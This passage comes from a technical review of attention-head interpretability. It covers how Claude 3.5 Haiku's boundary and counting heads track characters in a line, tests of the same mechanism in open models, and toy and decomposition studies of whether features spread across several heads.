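The line-width head that Luger and colleagues re-examined is part of a larger mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had already traced most of the mechanism's steps in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). It is the clearest documented case of heads doing the same kind of work on different parts of a range. These heads divide the work by the number of characters left before the end of a line, so researchers can plot each head's response against that number. With induction heads, researchers first have to guess which property of the text divides the work.

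### The line-breaking task

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. In such text the model should predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths, whereas a human reader can see the right margin.

In one of the study's prompts, the lines wrap at 50 characters and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, over the limit, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should continue on the same line.

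The model therefore needs the line width (which it has to infer from earlier lines), the number of characters so far, the difference between the two, and the length of the word it is about to predict. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

To see how the model represents the character count, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens at each count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. Within these six dimensions, the averages form a smooth, twisting curve a little like a helix, with neighbouring counts next to each other.

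A straight line would be a poor way to store so many values. With equal spacing, the point for 150 would lie 150 times as far from the origin as the point for 1, but transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, which would remove most of that difference. A curve with enough dimensions to bend in can keep its points apart while keeping them all at a similar distance from the origin. The stored count is still approximate, and probes (simple classifiers that read a quantity from the model's activations) had a typical error of about five characters after layer 1.

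### How one head detects the end of a line

A boundary head attends from the current token to the last line break. Its query carries the current character count $i$, and its key carries the line width $k$, which the model stores at the line break. The attention score should be high only when $k - i$ is small.

A simplified version with two dimensions shows how a fixed matrix can do this. Put every count on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, so that 42 lies at 84 degrees and 50 at 100 degrees, and put the widths on the same circle. The dot product of two points is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the count equals the width and the line is already full. But suppose the head's query matrix turns every count forward by 16 degrees, or eight characters. The count 42 now coincides with the width 50, and with $r = k - i$ characters remaining the score is

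$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (i + 8 - k)\big) = \cos\big(2^\circ \times (r - 8)\big)$$

The score peaks when eight characters remain, whether the line is 50 characters wide or 120. This would not be possible if the count were stored as a single number, because the score would then be the count multiplied by the width. A count of 42 would score 2,100 on a 50-character line, where eight characters remain, and 4,200 on a 100-character line, where 58 remain.

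Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, which allows a sharper peak but also produces faint secondary peaks, though the softmax keeps these from mattering much. Gurnee and colleagues show that a curve built from waves of several frequencies can slide along itself when multiplied by a fixed matrix, which most curves cannot do. Such waves describe Haiku's curve nearly as well as the best possible choice of directions.

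Gurnee and colleagues tested this account on the boundary head's weights. They trained one set of probes for the 150 counts and another for the 150 widths, then multiplied the first set by the head's query matrix and the second by its key matrix. In the residual stream, a count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After multiplication by these matrices, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each count was most similar to a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

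### Why one boundary head is not enough

Haiku has several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three per layer, and each head in a set matches character counts to line widths at a different offset. The appendix shows one head that aligns equal counts and widths, another that shifts counts towards larger widths, and a third that shifts them towards smaller ones. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how much three heads attended to the line break on real text, each head peaked at a different distance from the end of the line. Their response curves overlapped and together covered the range.

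The output of boundary head 0 rises and then falls as the number of characters remaining increases, so it is similar with 5 and with 17 remaining. A model that relied on this head alone could not determine whether "aluminum" fits. The head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15.

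The table gives an invented example with three heads. Each head's response is 1 at its peak and falls linearly to 0 at 12 characters from the peak. Head A adds its response in the direction (0, 1), head B in the direction (1, 0) and head C in the direction (−1, 0).

| Characters remaining | Head A (peak at 11) | Head B (peak at 17) | Head C (peak at 5) | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0.5) |
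| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| 17 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 23 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |

Head A does not distinguish 5 from 17, head B does not distinguish 11 from 23, and head C does not distinguish 17 from 23, but the sums for all four distances are different. Heads A and B would be enough to separate these four distances. Head C only moves some of them further apart. For example, the points for 5 and 11 are 1.1 apart with it and 0.7 apart without it. The ambiguity of a single head is a reason to have more than one, but it does not explain why Haiku's sets contain about three.

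In Haiku, two directions account for 92% of the variation in the representation of characters remaining. Each head's output stays close to a straight line in the plane spanned by these directions, while the sum of the outputs is a curve with evenly spaced points.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single head could not have produced this curve. In the simplest case, a head divides its attention between the line break and a default token. If $a(r)$ is the attention on the line break, the output is

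$$a(r)\, W_O W_V\, x_{\text{break}} + \big(1 - a(r)\big)\, W_O W_V\, x_{\text{default}}$$

As $r$ changes, the head's output moves back and forth between two fixed points, so it traces a straight segment however complicated $a(r)$ is. The outputs of several heads can add up to a curve if their segments point in different directions. More generally, a head's output is a weighted average of transformed inputs, so the curvature of those inputs limits how curved the output can be.

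The general version of the argument is too strong as stated. Attention weights are not a linear function of the count, so a single head could trace a curved path by shifting its attention across three or more tokens with different values. The boundary heads evidently do little of this, since their outputs are almost one-dimensional. The argument also assumes that no MLP layer adds curvature, though one could. Still, after finding the first boundary head, the team used the argument to predict that there had to be others, and then found them.

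The boundary heads complement one another, but their inputs overlap, since several of them respond at most distances. Later layers can read the distance only from the sum of the heads' outputs, so the group is close to an example of attention superposition. Near the end of the model, the representations of the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues calculated identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

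### The heads that count characters

Other heads in the first two layers supply most of the character count that the boundary heads need. Gurnee and colleagues first describe an idealised counting head, which gives a fixed share of its attention, say 0.1, to each token since the last line break and the rest to the line break. The line break contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes in proportion to its length, so the output grows as the line does. After ten tokens, no attention is left on the line break and the head cannot count any further. Longer lines therefore require several heads that start counting at different points.

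In rough terms, each of Haiku's counting heads attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then, at a point that differs from head to head, starts spreading its attention over a window of recent tokens. The share of attention on the line break is therefore a rough measure of how many tokens the line contains, and the OV circuit converts it into a character count using the average token length.

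Head 1 in layer 0, for instance, attends to the line break for about four tokens. During that time, its output raises the weight on counts from 5 to 20 and lowers it on counts from 30 to 80, which is reasonable because three tokens usually come to about 15 characters. Once the head no longer attends to the line break, it writes a count of about 40, or eight tokens of about five characters each. It then adjusts for the length of the tokens in its window. Tokens shorter than four characters raise the weight on counts from 10 to 35 relative to counts above 40, and tokens of five or more characters do the opposite. When the head splits its attention between the line break and other tokens, its output lies between these cases.

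One such head gives only a coarse estimate of the character count. In layer 0, each head's output lies roughly along a straight ray. As with the boundary heads, the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Heads in layer 1 repeat the operation but can also read the estimate from layer 0. Their individual outputs are already curved, which fits the argument about inputs. Adding these outputs gives a more precise estimate.

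The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Using the eleven heads instead of the five reduces the typical error by about a third. These figures come from adding up the heads' outputs and finding the count whose probe matches best. They leave out the MLP layers, whose effect on the count was about a quarter as large as the heads'. They also describe whole groups, so they do not show how much accuracy the model would lose without any one of the eleven.

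The model seems to measure line width in a similar way, but with a partly different set of heads. Counting heads use the previous line break as their default token, which presumably has to work differently when the current token is itself a line break. According to Luger and colleagues, counting heads in the previous layer contribute to the line-width head that also handles years and long words.

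### What the interventions tested

Most of the causal evidence concerns the directions that the heads write to. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the directions that hold the character count in one early layer, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random directions. Zeroing the character-count directions substantially raised the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions for line breaking and little else.

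In a finer intervention, the team changed the count instead of deleting it. On the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count. Changing only the six directions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. Both experiments gave similar results on the two-dimensional representation of characters remaining, which the boundary heads write to.

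In ordinary text, some of the heads attend from one line break to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, they attend instead to the marker "@@", after which a new count may have to start. In another experiment, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 without the marker.

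The team then inserted 180 other two-character strings in the same places. With most of them, a line break remained the top prediction. A few, mostly from programming code, seriously disrupted that prediction, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This is the study's closest thing to a causal test of the heads, but an inserted string can also affect the model in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate one head's contribution from another's.

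Neither the main text nor the appendix reports an ablation of a single boundary or counting head. The response curves suggest that removing head 0 would do the most harm when a line is almost full, because it is the only one of the three heads whose output varies strongly below five characters. An average over all line breaks could hide much of that harm. Boundary heads in other layers might also partly compensate, since their sets have similar relative offsets.

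### Tests on open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break at the right place. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last break.

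| Model | Layer where the probe did best | Probe $R^2$ | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma-3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2 models) |

The pattern was weakest in GPT-2. Even its largest version predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the gap comes from the training data. GPT-2 Small is therefore a poor model in which to look for boundary heads, although it is the one where researchers have studied groups of heads most closely.

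In Haiku, a linear probe for the count already reached 0.985 after layer 1, while in the other models the count was easiest to read in later layers. A readable count did not guarantee good predictions. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicted far fewer breaks. Gemma-3 models did well at the task, although the probe found only a weak signal in the one tested.

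In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the average activations formed a smooth curve that turned steadily as the count rose. Sinii and Balagansky fitted a straight line to the curve's angle in the plane of its two main directions, and found one full turn roughly every 155 characters. Since every line in the test was about 150 characters long, it isn't clear whether this period comes from the models or from the line width. Repeating the analysis with other line widths would help settle this.

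These measurements are correlational, but there is some causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the curve's three main directions at layer 5, where the probe had done best, sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested. Like the main interventions on Haiku, this experiment tests the shared directions and does not show which heads write to them.

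Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined individual heads, but for other quantities, such as the indentation of Python code and the size of numbers. They averaged the activations for each value and measured the distances between these averages before and after applying a head's query matrix. The head's "twist" score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, but 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma-2 models. The Qwen3-4B heads with the highest scores for indentation kept its levels in order. For the size of numbers, the highest score in Qwen3-4B was 0.72, but the order was lost.

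The high scores in Qwen3-4B are not evidence of a few specialised heads, because its heads twisted more in general. The low scores in Gemma do not rule out boundary heads either, because a head that only rotated the curve, as in the circle example, would leave the distances between points unchanged and have a twist score of zero. Finding boundary heads in an open model would require comparing the curve of counts after the query matrix with the curve of widths after the key matrix, and checking whether different heads match them at different offsets.

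## Features that no single head carries

The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to attention superposition, but Luger and colleagues do not count them as an example because each head can be interpreted by itself, even though later layers depend on the sum of their outputs. In a true example, a behaviour would be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several heads are considered together. As of May 2026, the researchers suspected that such behaviours exist but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The evidence comes from toy models and from methods that describe a real attention layer in terms of new components, many of which span several heads.

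### Toy models of attention superposition

The first toy model appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of short research notes. The model was a one-layer transformer trained to learn skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form [A] … [B] → [C] that predict C when the current token is B and A occurred somewhere earlier. The training data were random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams, such as [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5], occurred more often than chance. These two rules are "OV-incoherent" because they share their first token. As with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", a single head cannot carry both without errors. When the data contained more such rules than the model had heads, training spread each rule over at least two heads.

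Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* cast doubt on the label by showing that two heads are enough to implement a large number of these rules with no loss. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if [0] had occurred. If the sequence contains [0], head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output. With an arbitrary strength of 5, the logit of [4] is as follows.

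| Sequence | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0] earlier, [1] now | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No [0], [1] now | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The model performs two operations, predicting and cancelling, and has two heads to do them. A hundredth rule would require another entry in each head's OV circuit but not a third head, so the model was never short of heads. Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description.

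In practice, the trained models divided the rules between the two heads, rather than having one head do all the predicting and the other all the cancelling. Presumably each head predicts for its own rules and cancels for the other's. Each head's role would therefore look muddled, although the two have a clear explanation as a pair. A badly chosen test set would also hide what the cancelling head does. On sequences that contain [0], that head writes nothing, so removing it does no harm. Removing it does damage only on sequences without [0], where the model then predicts [4] after every [1].

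Other researchers then looked for a task that would force heads to interfere with one another. In their task, the current token is always the same and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice), some irrelevant tokens from 5 to 11, and a final 0. At the 0, the model must identify which of the ten possible unordered pairs of signal tokens appeared. They called the task "OV-coherent" because a head that attends to a given token no longer has to serve several different current tokens.

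A model with two heads solved it perfectly, usually with the heads prioritizing the signals in opposite orders. Head 0 attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. Head 1 uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Whichever two signals occur, each head attends to a different one.

On the input 7 4 10 3 0, head 0 attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so the pair cannot contain a 2, and head 0 raises the logits of the remaining pairs with a 3: (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Head 1 attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and raises the logits of (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). Either head alone would leave three candidates, but (3, 4) is the only pair whose logit both heads raise.

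A reader objected that one head can do the whole job. Suppose the head attends equally to both signals and, for each signal, adds 3 to the logit of the pair that repeats it and 2 to every other pair that contains it. With a 3 and a 4 in the sequence, the averages are 2 for (3, 4), 1.5 for (3, 3) and (4, 4), and 1 for the other pairs containing a 3 or a 4. The right answer has the highest logit, and larger weights can make its lead as large as desired. If the 3 is repeated, (3, 3) gets 3 and the other pairs containing a 3 get 2. The head needs only enough dimensions to tell four tokens apart, so the two heads had room to spare, even though they seemed to be squeezing in ten answers.

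The model's builders replied that two heads with a single dimension each also solve the task, and that the shortcut does not fit there. But they conceded that interference between heads is not enough for superposition. Strictly, superposition requires more features than the components have room for. If a model has only spread a job over heads with plenty of room, the right change of description puts the job back together, whereas some interference remains under any description if the model has packed in too many features.

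Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that has this shortage by construction. The researchers generated data with five attention features, each with its own attention pattern $A^f$ and OV matrix $W^f$, and asked a model to reproduce the combined result with two heads. The model received the five patterns ready-made. All it learned was how much of each feature to put into each head, a pair of numbers $m_f = (m_{1f}, m_{2f})$, and it used the same numbers to mix the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying out the sum of the two heads shows what it was up against:

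$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_f m_{hf}A^f\Big)\,x\,\Big(\sum_g m_{hg}W^g\Big) \;=\; \sum_{f,g} (m_f\cdot m_g)\; A^f x\, W^g$$

The task requires only the terms with $f = g$. In all the others, one feature's information travels along another feature's route. These other terms would vanish if the five vectors $m_f$ were perpendicular to one another, but a plane can contain only two mutually perpendicular directions. After training, the five vectors formed a regular arrangement much like those features form in toy models of neurons. This happened when the OV matrices were sparse but mostly not when they were dense, which fits the formula, because sparse patterns and matrices seldom interfere on the same input.

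So heads can hold more features than there are heads. This result doesn't establish that they do so in a language model, because this toy model never had to form an attention pattern from queries and keys. Luger and colleagues doubt that any of the toy models, including Anthropic's, captures something that happens in real heads.

### Tying each feature to one head

If each feature in a real layer belonged to one head, a description that assigns every feature to one head should lose nothing. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer transformer with a tool they call a multi-token transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input in three steps.

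An encoder reads the residual stream at every position $j$ and computes how active each feature is there, $e_f(x_j)$, as a sparse autoencoder would. The transcoder then moves these activations to later positions. For this it borrows the attention patterns of the layer's own heads, and each feature has a learned list of weights $\lambda_{f,h}$, its "head loadings", that say how to combine them. At the destination, a decoder turns what arrives into a vector $d_f$ in the stream. Apart from constants, the prediction is

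$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\,e_f(x_j)$$

Training a transcoder minimises the squared error of its prediction plus a penalty on active features. The transcoder jointly learns what information to move and which heads move it, whereas the attention-output autoencoders of Kissane and colleagues start from the heads' outputs.

Many of the 100,000 features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings. Jermyn and colleagues then trained a second version in which each feature could keep only its largest loading and so had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token to reach the same error. Its features also looked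 worse and attended much more often between tokens with no apparent connection.

Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate update towards superposition. They also asked readers to treat everything in the report as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

Some gap was bound to appear. The full version can imitate any single-head version by setting all the other loadings to zero, so at its best it can't do worse. Only the size of the gap is informative, and ordinary complementary heads could account for a good part of it. Consider two induction heads like 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small, which both respond to long prefixes while only 5.5 responds to short ones. A feature with two loadings can cover both heads. A feature with one loading gets either the short or the long prefixes slightly wrong, and the transcoder has to spend a second feature on the difference. That doubles the count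 without any shortage of heads. (Exact duplicates would not have this effect, because one head's pattern, scaled up, can stand in for both.)

Subtraction also produces features that no single head carries. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. Attention weights are never negative, so it takes at least two single-head features to represent each of these. The researchers did not know what these features are for, and the features may be an artifact of the transcoder rather than part of the model.

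The single-head version may also be hard to train. It has to choose a head for each feature while it is still learning what the feature is, and a feature that settles on the wrong head early may never move. The same team had run into this kind of trouble earlier, when they tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one made of simpler heads. They found some interpretable heads but set the method aside for the time being because they could not get it to train well.

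The odd-looking features are harder to explain by flexibility alone. If two complementary heads merely overlap, each single-head feature should still attend between related tokens. Attention between unrelated tokens suggests that one head's pattern serves several purposes at once, and that other heads normally cancel the parts irrelevant to a given feature. But a badly trained transcoder would also have messy features. A useful control would be to train both versions on an artificial layer in which every feature has its own head. If the single-head version still needs twice as many features there, the gap comes from the method.

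### One feature in two layers

Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features also spread across layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, a second on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. They chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. The team considered this significant evidence that attention represents features across layers.

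The halved feature count is significant evidence that the two layers have something in common, but one would also expect it if layer 10 simply repeated what layer 4 had done. Suppose an induction head in layer 4 copies "board", and another in layer 10 copies "board" again. Two separate autoencoders would need one feature each, while a joint one would need a single feature for both heads. The heads would then be duplicates, each carrying the whole feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes more generally between a feature that persists through several layers and one that the layers form jointly. It notes that an earlier study of features spanning several layers could not rule out the simpler possibility that an early layer forms the feature and later layers amplify it.

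Both layers were chosen because they do the same job, which makes repetition more likely. A better test would be to remove the feature's contribution from one layer and check whether the model can still use the feature through the other layer's contribution.

### Thousands of small heads

Multi-token transcoders reuse the attention patterns of the original heads, so a feature can only be a blend of those patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction with Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that learn their own patterns.

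Each small head $u$ reads one direction $w_v^u$ of the residual stream and writes one direction $w_o^u$. Its activation at position $i$ is a single number, and the layer's output is the sum over the $K$ small heads with the largest activations:

$$z_i^u = \sum_{j\le i} A^u_{ij}\,(w_v^u\cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

The query and key matrices keep their original size because shrinking them made the replacement much worse. To keep the number of parameters manageable, small heads share these matrices in groups of 64 or 128. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. He and colleagues trained the small heads on 800 million tokens to predict the original layer's output.

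In automated interpretability tests, where a language model tries to describe what a unit responds to, Lorsa's small heads were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3, and tied in the other 15. The method also recovered known types of heads, including induction heads and successor heads (which continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday").

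He and colleagues then matched the small heads with the original ones and found that about 25% of the small heads were spread over several original heads. This figure depends on how much of a small head must lie outside its main original head to count as spread. Their most detailed example is a small head in Pythia-160M that copies "you" by induction. After "thank", for instance, it attends to a "you" that followed an earlier "thank" and predicts "you" again. It is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, though, so this example could arise without superposition if the two heads do the same work.

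The percentage is also of units, not jobs. Lorsa splits induction by the word copied, just as autoencoders do, so one pair of overlapping induction heads could produce hundreds of "spread" units. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size of operation by grouping features with similar head loadings. The group sizes followed a smooth curve from small to large, with no gap to show where one job ends and another begins.

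In Lorsa, several units clearly carry one quantity jointly, but these units are Lorsa's own small heads rather than the model's attention heads. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three of these small heads carry the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more do the same for 62. So even splitting attention into units much smaller than heads doesn't guarantee that each unit carries a complete fact.

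### Pieces that cut across heads

All the methods so far start from activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They trained the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible on any given input and its output changes little when any combination of the others is removed, even one chosen adversarially to do the most damage.

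In an attention layer, the query matrices of all the heads form one matrix, so a single piece of it can contribute to the queries of several heads, and almost all pieces did. In the second layer, no query or key piece lay entirely in one head.

Large weights in several heads are only weak evidence that the heads work together, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested one behaviour causally. The layer has a typical previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, but several other heads also attend to recent tokens. One query piece and one key piece, both in use on more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short distances in most of the layer's heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this attention.

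With a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "and", the same query piece makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, again in most heads. So one behaviour is spread across several heads, and the typical previous-token head does more than attend to the previous token.

The heads' outputs are less uniform. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the stream from which each head copies, the overlap was about at chance level or slightly below it. The evidence is weak, as they say, but it suggests that the heads attend to the same recent tokens to copy different information from them. A single head can copy only a small part of the stream, so several heads can copy more. This would be the reverse of the induction heads in Haiku, which copy in the same way but match different relationships. In the terms of this reference, both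 are complementary groups rather than superposition.

The method keeps the number of pieces in use low, regardless of how many heads each piece spans. If five heads read the same direction, it therefore favours one piece spanning all five over a separate piece for each. Removing the shared piece affects all five heads by construction, so the interesting result is that such a piece exists and has one recognisable effect on attention.

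*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) supports a similar view of heads in image models, using a simpler method. It measures how unevenly contributions to a classification are spread across the 12 heads of a vision transformer, and repeats the measurement with 12 random groups of dimensions. The real heads were only slightly more uneven than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation from image to image. Individual dimensions were much more selective than heads. This result concerns average specialisation in a different kind of model, and the method would miss a few specialised heads among many unspecialised ones.

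### Shared heads for independent computations

In all of these studies, nobody knows the true features. If a head looks uninterpretable, it may have several roles or perform one part of a joint computation, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong decomposition. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* avoids this problem by using transformers trained on artificial data for which theory specifies the right computation.

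The data come from factored processes, each with several hidden parts that change independently and jointly determine each token. To predict well, a model has to estimate the state of each part and update these estimates, or "beliefs", at every token. It can store each belief in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. This takes fewer dimensions than a joint representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) illustrates this with two simple factors, for which a joint representation varies in three dimensions and a factored one in two.

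*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how much an earlier token should still count from the eigenvalues of the process, which describe how quickly the influence of its past fades. An eigenvalue of ½ means that a token's influence halves at each step, and −½ means that it also changes sign each time. A single head whose value vectors depend only on the token cannot produce this alternation, because attention weights are never negative, but two heads with opposite outputs can.

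*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that independent beliefs in separate subspaces need not have separate heads. For each factor, theory fixes only the total that all heads together contribute to its subspace, and the heads can divide that total in many ways. An invented example with two heads and two factors shows how misleading the individual attention maps can be.

| | Current token | One back | Two back |
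|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attention of head B | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Delivered to factor 1 (B minus 0.3 × A) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Delivered to factor 2 (1.3 × A minus B) | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Both heads contribute to both factors, because their OV circuits write to both subspaces with different strengths and signs. The summed outputs are exactly right, with factor 1 halving at each step and factor 2 halving and alternating in sign. Neither head's attention map looks like steady decay or alternation.

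The lower two rows illustrate the idea behind "effective subspace attention", the quantity that the study introduces. It combines each head's attention with what the head's OV circuit delivers to a given subspace. In the simplest case, where head $h$ passes on factor $n$'s signal with strength $c^h_n$, it would be

$$E^{\,n}_{ij} = \sum_h c^h_n\, A^h_{ij}$$

This sum stays the same however the model divides it among its heads. For example, a second model could replace head B with a head C whose weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Then 0.7 × C alone gives factor 1, and A minus 0.7 × C gives factor 2. Removing head A would leave factor 1 untouched in this model but disturb both factors in the first. Both models perform the same computation, so a researcher who compared them head by head would find a difference that does not affect the output.

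In transformers trained on these processes, some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one factor, and some contributed to several. The division depended on the eigenvalues, the number of heads available and the course of training.

This is the cleanest evidence for looking beyond single heads, because the right answer is known, but it also comes from the most artificial setting. To apply the measure to a language model, researchers must first know which subspace a feature occupies. They don't know this for most behaviours, but they do for the count of remaining characters in Haiku, so line breaking would be a natural place to try the measure.

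### The case for heads

The single head is still a useful unit. He and colleagues found that about three quarters of Lorsa's units do not spread over several heads, and the induction features in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoders relied mainly on heads already identified as induction heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that a few late heads carry the information Pythia models use to make a verb agree in number with its subject. Often one head clearly leads, scoring over 50% in tests of both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B the leading head is 13.7, with 15.2 as a weaker second channel, and the other heads contribute almost nothing. Luger and colleagues' answer-selection head, which copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, may be a single head with a single general role.

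There is also a theoretical argument that a head's weights reveal the features it uses. The combined query-key matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ has a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the head's attention score as a sum of simple tests:

$$x_i^\top\,\Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term multiplies the current token's component along one direction $u_k$ by the earlier token's component along one direction $v_k$, weighted by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. This is one convenient way to write the matrix, and there is no obvious reason why its directions should match features the model uses.

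Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, argue that the singular vectors of attention heads often align with features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and to attend whenever one particular feature, $w_0$, occurs in the current token and another, $w_1$, in the earlier one. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along $w_0$ and $w_1$. This happens because the score should be high for this pair and low for every other, which pulls $\Omega w_1$ towards $w_0$ and away from the other features. They also proved that the alignment is exact when the features fill the space evenly and only one pair matters, and approximate when the features overlap a little.

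This result held for 20 pairs at once, in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions. The features that the head uses moved until they were at right angles to the rest, and the pairs that mattered most lined up first. In real models the true features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of this alignment. If singular vectors line up with features, and a token contains only a few of the features a head uses, then a few terms of the sum should account for most of an attention score. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia.

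The result lets researchers list candidate features for a head with one pass through the model, without training an autoencoder. But it only covers heads that use fewer features than they have dimensions. When a head uses more features than it has dimensions, which is when superposition would arise, the features can't all be at right angles, so they can't all line up with singular vectors. A clean list of 20 feature pairs also doesn't show that a head has only one function. *Beyond Components* uses the same decomposition to separate independent computations within single heads, which supports analysing units smaller than a head. And because the analysis examines one head at a time, it can't show that the same pair also appears in a neighbouring head.

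The architecture gives another reason to keep treating the head as a unit of analysis. The softmax makes tokens compete for attention within each head, but not between heads. Anthropic's two-head solution depends on this competition, because head 1 attends to [0] if it can and to the current token otherwise. Splitting the head's scores into separate terms, or looking at one pair of tokens at a time, hides this rule because the rule depends on how the scores compare. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation, and they do not know how often real heads rely on such rules.

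## What removing one head shows and what it hides

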